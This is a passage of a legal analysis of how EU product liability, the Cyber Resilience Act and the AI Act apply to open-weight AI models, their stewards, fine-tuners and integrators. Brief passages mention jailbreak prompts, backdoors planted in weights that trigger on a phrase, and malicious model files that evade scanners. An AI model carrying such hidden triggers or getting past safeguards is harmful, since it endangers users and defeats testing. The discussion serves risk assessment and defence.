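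The Cyber Resilience Act places its main duties on manufacturers. Under the Commission's final guidance of 27 July 2026, C(2026) 5252, whether a publisher is a manufacturer depends on how it earns money from the software. According to Orrick, a publisher who charges for open-source software places it on the market and becomes its manufacturer, but a free version is not placed on the market even if the same publisher sells a nearly identical paid one. Offering optional consultancy or training separately does not change this, nor does a donation link, even if donations exceed the publisher's costs, unless donating is in effect the price of access.

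A free program can still be on the market if its publisher uses it to monetise something else, or requires personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability. The Commission's March draft gives an example of such monetisation: a free VPN application through which users can pay for extra servers. Nobody buys anything through a weights file, so it differs from the VPN. But if B also gave away a desktop application that sends difficult requests to its paid service, that application would closely resemble the VPN.

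The hosted service is mostly outside the Act, which covers software that users run on their own systems. Orrick notes that software executed remotely regularly falls outside its scope. A hosted service is covered when it is the remote part of a product, as B's servers would be for the desktop application.

B's weights are therefore probably not on the market under this Act, even though B profits from the same model. If national courts read the Product Liability Directive the same way, B would have a stronger argument that its downloads are non-commercial.

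D is a manufacturer if its release is software. It must then assess cybersecurity risks, design the product securely, handle vulnerabilities and show that the product conforms. The support period is normally at least five years, though Orrick notes that it can be shorter for products with a shorter expected use, as many AI models have. C would be in a similar position if its licence were not open source. It could no longer rely on the rules for free versions, and a company that regularly gives away models to promote its business may well be supplying them commercially.

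### Open-source software stewards

A publisher who is not a manufacturer may still be an open-source software steward, a category created by the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 3(14) defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that systematically gives sustained support to the development of specific open-source products "intended for commercial activities" and ensures their viability. Because a steward must be a legal person, an individual cannot be one. *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?*, an explainer from the German open-source cooperative OSADL, describes the Apache Software Foundation and KDE e.V. as very probable stewards.

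Article 24 requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling and voluntary reporting of vulnerabilities. A steward must also cooperate with market surveillance authorities and give them the documentation on request.

Reporting duties increase with the support a steward gives. A steward involved in development must report vulnerabilities attackers are actively exploiting. One that provides the IT systems used for development must report severe incidents affecting them. Under the Commission's March draft, an organisation that only manages a project's branding, events or donations has neither duty, but should pass on what it learns to the people maintaining the software. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, the successive reports have deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days.

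It is unclear what such a report would cover for a model. A flaw in inference code that lets an attacker take over a server is clearly a vulnerability. A prompt that bypasses a model's safety training might be one too, but people find such prompts constantly, and requiring a report on each within a day would be unworkable.

Stewards do not face the administrative fines that manufacturers do, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Authorities can still order a steward to correct a breach. Stewards may not put the CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU rules, on the software they support.

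Article 24 applies from 11 December 2027, but it is less clear when stewards must start reporting. The reporting rules in Article 14 have applied since 11 September 2026. They address manufacturers, and only Article 24(3) extends them to stewards. On a literal reading, stewards need not report until December 2027. However, the EU's cybersecurity agency built its reporting platform for both groups, and in June 2026 it demonstrated the workflow for a "manufacturer (or steward)", according to the European Commission's *5th Meeting of the Expert Group on Cybersecurity of Products* (2026). A steward who learns of an exploited vulnerability before December 2027 can report it voluntarily.

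### Could a laboratory or a hosting site be a steward?

A company that publishes an open model, fixes its code and releases updates for businesses to build on fits the definition of a steward well. B and C would both be stewards on these facts. A university that uploads weights alongside a paper but gives no sustained support would not be a steward. If it keeps maintaining the model for commercial users, its non-profit status means the model is not treated as placed on the market, but the university can still be a steward.

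The *Stewards Playbook* from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, stresses that an organisation can be a steward for one project and a manufacturer for another, and that its role can even differ between versions of the same software. A laboratory that publishes several models therefore has to classify each release separately.

It is harder to say whether model-hosting sites are stewards. Recital 19 lists hosting software and managing collaboration platforms among the forms of sustained support, which seems to describe a site like Hugging Face. But a steward supports specific products and ensures their viability, and a site that accepts uploads from anyone does neither for most of what it hosts. The Commission's March draft includes an example in which a public package repository has no obligations for a library that a developer uploads. Hugging Face could more easily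 be a steward for the open-source software it maintains itself, such as its Transformers library for running models. The result is similar under the AI Act, where the Commission treats the developer who uploads a model, not the repository, as its provider.

Companies that help a project occasionally have more reason to worry. The Cybersecurity Coalition complains that the final guidance still does not exempt incidental support. The words "systematically" and "sustained" should protect a cloud company that donates computing time once. They offer less protection to a company whose engineers spend a few hours a month on a model's inference code, particularly if the project would struggle without them. The absence of fines limits the damage, but a company that fears an unwanted legal role may stop helping, and that would not improve the software's security.

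### Are weights software?

All of this assumes that an open-weight release is software. Article 3(4) of the Cyber Resilience Act requires software to consist of computer code. The Commission's March draft guidance divides computer code into machine code and source code, and weights alone do not fit easily into either category. The final guidance keeps both categories, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

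The best argument for including weights is that source code need not run directly on a processor. Another program can interpret it, and an inference program could be said to interpret the weights. But an interpreter normally follows instructions that someone wrote, and weights are a table of numbers that contains no such instructions. A more practical argument is that weights can carry their own security risks, such as hidden behaviour that an attacker planted during training. Those risks are a reason to regulate weights, but they don't show that lawmakers did so.

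Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies can also depend on the file format. Some older weights files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. Such a file includes computer code under any interpretation of the term. Newer formats such as safetensors store only the numbers and a description of them, so a publisher who uses them has a better claim to be outside the Act.

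Treating weights as software would also require deciding what their source code is, because open-source status under the Cyber Resilience Act depends on publishing it. If the source is the training code and data, most open-weight models do not qualify, and their publishers could not be stewards. If the weights are their own source, publishing them is enough. The sensible solution is to treat the inference code as the software and the weights as data the code needs. The Act would then cover a normal release as a whole, and its publisher could meet the open-source condition by publishing the code. Someone who posts only weights would probably have no duties under the Act.

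The Commission has not settled any of this. In June 2026 it told its expert group that it was tentatively working towards separate guidance on the overlap with the AI Act by the end of the year. It listed security requirements, conformity assessment and incident reporting as topics, but not the status of weights.

### The outcome for the four publishers

The table assumes a general-purpose model without systemic risk, a qualifying licence (for A, B and C), published information on architecture and usage, and a release that counts as software.

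| Publisher | AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| A: university, Apache 2.0 | Exempt from documentation and representative duties; copyright policy and training summary remain if the upload is a placing on the market | Not a manufacturer; a steward only if it gives sustained support for commercial use |
| B: company, Apache 2.0, sells hosted access | Same exemption under the guidelines, since paid access is optional; the two remaining duties apply | Probably a steward for the free weights; hosted access alone is outside the Act |
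| C: company, free weights, sells a stronger closed model | Same exemption for the free model, with the two remaining duties; full duties for the closed one | Probably a steward for the free model; a manufacturer of the closed one if customers run it themselves |
| D: company, weights in exchange for marketing data | No exemption; all duties of a general-purpose model provider | Manufacturer, with full duties |

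The Commission's guidance on the AI Act and its guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act differ on when a publisher places something on the market. The AI Act guidance lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. Under the Cyber Resilience Act guidance, open-source software that nobody monetises is not on the market, wherever the publisher uploads it. Yet both laws define "making available on the market" as supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free.

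The Commission has a reason for reading the AI Act more broadly. The Act exempts only models that nobody monetises, and if those models were never on the market, the exemption would cover nothing. This argument works for companies, which can supply a model commercially without charging for it, but it does not explain why a university's upload should count as placing a model on the market. The guidelines require the upload example to be read case by case, in line with the Act's definitions. The Commission also explained in a footnote that it had raised its compute threshold for general-purpose models because several smaller example models came from non-commercial research groups, and it considered these unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover.

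A university could therefore argue that it owes nothing under the AI Act, not even a copyright policy. It would find it harder to rely on the Act's separate exclusion for models developed solely for scientific research, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone use the model for any purpose. Writing a short copyright policy and filling in the Commission's template for the training summary is probably less work than arguing the point, at least for a university that kept records of its training data.

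## Liability of companies that integrate or fine-tune open-weight models

A company that sells a product containing an exempt open-source model is strictly liable for the model's defects, while the model's developer is not. According to recital 15 of the Product Liability Directive, this is because the company placed a product on the market and the developer did not. The Directive applies to the company's product, but a university, for example, does not become liable because a company used its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) obscures this distinction by stating that the Directive applies fully to open-weight models in revenue-generating products.

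### A health app injures its user

Suppose a company builds university A's weights into a consumer health app and starts selling it in 2027. The app reads the user's heart rate from a watch and sets the speed of a connected treadmill. One evening the model treats a dangerously high heart rate as a low one and speeds the treadmill up. The user falls, breaks a wrist and misses three weeks of work.

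Under Article 6 of the Directive, the user can claim medical costs, lost wages and, if national law provides for it, compensation for pain. Medically recognised psychological harm also counts. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, so the user could not use it to recover money if the app ordered the wrong supplements. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI agents: a company selling one under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for financial losses, which JPMorgan, for instance, leaves the customer to bear.

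Under Article 7, the app is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court would consider how the company presented the app, how people could foreseeably use it and which devices it controls. A notice that AI can make mistakes would not make an otherwise defective app safe (recital 31). The company also cannot avoid liability by blaming the model's unpredictability, because manufacturers remain liable if they design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour (recital 32). But the user cannot prove a defect merely by showing that a newer model would have done better.

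The user has a stronger claim because the app controlled a machine. If the app had only displayed bad training advice, the company could argue, as Wagner does for chatbots, that inaccurate information falls outside product liability.

Articles 9 and 10 make the user's claim easier to prove. Once the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as the watch's heart-rate record, the court can order the company to disclose its test results, prompts and logs. If the company fails to comply, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes one if the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A treadmill that accelerates under an exhausted runner probably meets the malfunction test.

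A further presumption helps the user when a case is technically too complex to prove in the usual way. The user then needs to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works. Because the user must still show likelihood, and recital 48 expressly aims to avoid reversing the burden of proof, *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) overstates the presumption's effect when it describes it as a far-reaching reversal.

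Open weights also help the user because an expert can download the same version of the model and repeat the test, which is impossible with a closed model that its provider has since replaced. The expert still needs the company's prompts and settings. The university is not a defendant, so the Directive does not require it to disclose anything.

Article 11 leaves the company with few good defences. Downloaded weights do not change by themselves, so a flaw in them was already present at the time of sale, and the company cannot successfully claim that it arose later. The company also controls the app's updates, so it remains liable if an update introduces a flaw or if it fails to supply one needed to keep the app safe.

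The company could also argue in its defence that the defect was undiscoverable, but courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not by what the company knew. The defence fails if the flaw became discoverable while the company could still update the app. It is especially hard to use for a popular open model because thousands of outsiders can test the model. EU countries may also exclude the defence for specific types of product if this is necessary, proportionate and in the public interest.

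If an attacker exploited a weakness in the app, the company would still owe the user full compensation. A court can reduce the award only for the user's own fault, such as negligently ignoring a safety update.

The result may be different if the app lets users load any model. A manufacturer is liable for components within its control, and under recital 18 it does not consent to a component merely by making it technically possible to connect it or by recommending a brand. If the user chose university A's weights and they were the only defective part, the user might have no strict-liability claim against anyone. A company that advertises a particular model as part of its app could not avoid liability on this ground.

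### When the developer supplied the weights commercially

Suppose publisher D supplied the weights in exchange for marketing data. If the weights are a product or component, D is liable alongside the app company as the manufacturer of a defective component. Under Article 12, the user can claim the whole amount from either of them, which matters most if the app company is a bankrupt start-up.

D has a defence that the app company lacks. Article 11(1)(f) protects a component manufacturer if the defect is attributable to the design of the finished product or to the product manufacturer's instructions. D could argue that a general language model should never control a treadmill without a separate speed limit. This defence would be weaker if D had advertised the model for controlling machines.

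If the app company compensates the user, it can seek reimbursement from D under Article 14, in accordance with national law. It has no such right against university A, because the article covers only parties that are liable under the Directive. The licence may also contain a disclaimer that could block the claim against D, depending on whether national law makes it enforceable between two companies.

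Small software makers get additional protection under Article 12(2). A company that integrates their software cannot seek reimbursement from them if it waived that right by contract. The software maker must have been a micro or small enterprise when it placed the component on the market. EU law defines this as having fewer than 50 staff and at most €10 million in turnover or balance sheet, counting any partner and linked companies. A start-up therefore keeps the protection if it grows later, but the subsidiary of a large group does not qualify.

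It is uncertain whether the standard disclaimer in Apache 2.0 is such a waiver. It excludes the publisher's liability to the licensee for damages. This arguably covers reimbursement claims, but the disclaimer doesn't mention them. A small publisher would be safer with an express waiver, although it would need a separate agreement with each integrator to avoid changing the licence.

### When a fine-tuner becomes the manufacturer

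Suppose another company fine-tunes a model for exercise coaching and sells the new weights to app makers. Article 8(2) treats a person as the manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it commercially or put it into service.

Article 4(18) looks first to product safety law to decide whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions:

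- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition of substantial modification should apply, so that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a manufacturer under the Directive. This would make the two laws consistent, but the AI Act's definition compares a changed system with the one the provider originally assessed. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment. The Directive's two conditions therefore seem to suit most fine-tuned models better. A model adapted to control a treadmill would probably meet those conditions.

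The change must also take place outside the manufacturer's control. Article 4(5) treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it, and an open-source licence authorises everyone to modify the model. A literal reading could leave a commercial publisher responsible for every fine-tune of its weights. A court would probably reject that reading, since a general copyright permission gives the publisher no say over what a particular fine-tuner does.

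A fine-tuner who counts as the manufacturer under Article 8(2) can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part that the modification did not affect. A company that replaces a car's engine can easily use this defence if the original brakes are faulty. The defence is harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning can change every weight, and even a small add-on module can affect all the model's outputs.

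Hacker and Holweg suggest running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the fine-tuner is responsible. If the original produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, its provider is responsible, and both can be liable if both contributed. For example, the original might output an unsafe speed in 1 of 1,000 tests and the modified model in 5 of 1,000. Although the defect already existed, the fine-tuner could not credibly claim that its changes had no effect on it.

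### Fine-tuning weights that were never on the market

Under Article 4(18), a "substantial modification" can only be made to a product that is already on the market or in service. University A's weights are not, because both require a commercial activity. Someone who fine-tunes them therefore cannot make a substantial modification under the Directive, however much the model changes.

The fine-tuner can still be liable. On the most natural reading of the text, the fine-tuner is the manufacturer of a new product, because Article 4(10) covers anyone who develops a product, and the fine-tuner's first sale places that product on the market. No court has yet ruled on this reading, but it fits recital 15, which makes the first commercial manufacturer liable for exempt software.

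On this reading, fine-tuning an exempt model is riskier than fine-tuning a commercial one. The defence for unaffected parts protects only those who modify a product under Article 8(2), so the fine-tuner of university A's weights would also be liable for flaws already in them. A court could extend the defence by analogy, but the injured person would then have no strict-liability claim for those flaws against either the university or the fine-tuner.

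Fine-tuners who give their models away can rely on the open-source exemption on the same terms as original developers. But a company that fine-tunes a model only for its own business may still be a manufacturer, since the definition in Article 4(10) includes anyone who makes a product for their own use.

### The AI Act's one-third threshold

The AI Act uses a different test to decide when a fine-tuner takes on the duties of a model provider. The European Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification as an indication of such a change if it used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

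The Commission's guidelines approximate the training compute of many large language models as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, which are the word fragments a model processes. The table applies this formula to a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens.

| Training | Tokens | Floating-point operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
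| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| A billion-token fine-tune | 1 billion | 4.2 × 10^20 |

The fine-tune uses one five-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. If a fine-tuner does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead sets the threshold for a model without systemic risk at one third of 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning a model of this size would reach that threshold at about 79 billion tokens. Publishers who disclose how many tokens they used therefore let fine-tuners use much more compute before reaching the threshold.

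A fine-tuner who crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

The company that fine-tuned the exercise model on a billion tokens would have no duties as a model provider, but it could be strictly liable for the broken wrist. The Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law, so the company cannot use the threshold as a defence against the injured user's claim.

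The difference is partly justified, because a regulator needs a rule that companies can check before they release a model, whereas a court can examine what the model did. But compute is a poor measure of danger, and Hacker and Holweg cite research in which even minimal fine-tuning made a model misbehave in ways unrelated to the fine-tuning. They would keep the threshold and add a short assessment of the likely consequences. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses the alternative of regulating a modified model only if it no longer meets the conditions under which the original developer argued that it was safe. That would follow risk more closely, but it would work only if the original developer had made and published such an argument.

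The AI Act has a separate test for finished systems. A company that turns a general-purpose system into a recruiting tool changes the system's purpose and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights. It is less clear whether a company becomes a provider when its staff merely use a general assistant to summarise CVs. Hacker and Holweg would treat a company as a provider as soon as it screens a few candidates with ChatGPT, while CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

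### Checking the model under the Cyber Resilience Act

The app company is also a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main obligations apply from December 2027. (If the app were a medical device, the medical device rules would apply instead.) According to Orrick, the company must exercise due diligence when it chooses open-source components, and the finished product must comply with the Act, but the company does not have to make each component comply on its own. If the company finds a vulnerability in the model or its inference code, it must fix the vulnerability, report it to whoever maintains the component and, where relevant, share any fix it has written.

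An integrator has to begin due diligence before opening the weights file. The law firm CMS reports that researchers found around 100 models on a large repository that ran malicious code when loaded, and that the repository's scanning partner flagged about 350,000 unsafe or suspicious issues. Attackers can also evade the scanners by compressing files in an unusual format. Integrators should prefer file formats that cannot contain code, record the exact version they downloaded and test the model in isolation first.

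CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of substantial modification under this Act. Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance suggests a narrower test for software updates, based on whether a change affects the product's purpose, cybersecurity risk or compliance. Training a model to answer more politely would be unlikely to qualify. The question makes little difference to the app company, which is already a manufacturer because it builds the model into its own product.

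### Developers outside the EU, importers and platforms

Some developers try to keep their models out of the EU. Tencent's licence for its Hunyuan models, for example, has excluded the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer that clearly rules out distribution and use in the EU is not the model's provider there. If a company nevertheless builds the model into a system for the EU market, it becomes the model's provider. It would probably breach the licence, and it would have to publish a summary of the training data, which it has never seen.

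The Directive has no equivalent rule. A developer that excluded the EU could argue that it did not place its model on the EU market, but the company that sold the product would remain liable.

When a manufacturer is based outside the EU, Article 8 also makes the importer liable. An importer is whoever places a product from outside the EU on the EU market. This is usually a separate company for physical goods, but when a foreign developer offers weights directly to people in the EU, the best reading is that the developer itself places them on the market, so there is no separate importer. A company that downloads the weights for its app is liable as the app's manufacturer in any case.

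Without an importer, someone injured by commercial weights they run at home could sue the foreign developer but might struggle to enforce a judgment. The developer's authorised representative in the EU can also be liable, and the Directive's definition seems broad enough to include a representative appointed under the AI Act. But the AI Act doesn't require developers of open-source models without systemic risk to appoint one. An injured person can therefore be left without a defendant in the EU if the model is commercial under the Directive but open source under the AI Act.

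If no responsible party in the EU can be identified, a distributor can be liable if it fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online platform where consumers conclude contracts with traders, but only if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product. A hosting site that clearly shows who uploaded a model should normally avoid this liability. If it sells access to the model under its own brand, however, it risks liability as a manufacturer.

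### Can integrators bear the risk?

The app company can prevent many injuries without understanding how the model works internally. It can limit the treadmill's speed in ordinary code, stop the machine when the user's heart rate is too high, and test the complete app with different users. Open weights make this easier because the company can keep using the version it tested. CMS notes that when a model is hosted, an update by its provider can suddenly change a product's security.

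Testing is much less effective at finding rare or hidden flaws. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, a company needs about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for the situations the company tested, so the tests could easily miss that an attacker had trained the model to misbehave after a particular phrase.

Insurance can spread the cost of the remaining risk, but one flaw in a popular model could injure users of many apps at once. Insurers dislike such linked losses, so a small company may have to accept a low coverage limit or exclusions for AI. The company cannot use its terms of use to reduce its liability to an injured person, because Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive prohibits limiting or excluding that liability by contract or national law.

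A contract with the model's developer could help more, but open-source releases rarely come with one. For commercial licences, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests clauses on documentation, audits, limits to fine-tuning and compensation for regulatory fines. Most of these clauses protect the developer from the company that modifies the model, and adding them to an open-source licence could make the model lose its AI Act exemption. Zhang's *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* lists "liability fragmentation" among the risks of fine-tuning. Joint liability reduces this problem for injured people, but an integrator must still pay all the compensation if the only other party that could contribute is exempt.

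A developer could instead sell an optional support contract promising to share the cost of claims. Because the contract is optional, the model could keep its AI Act exemption. A university may still refuse to offer one, because it would give up much of the protection that the exemption provides. A paid model from a solvent developer may then be cheaper for the app company than a free one.
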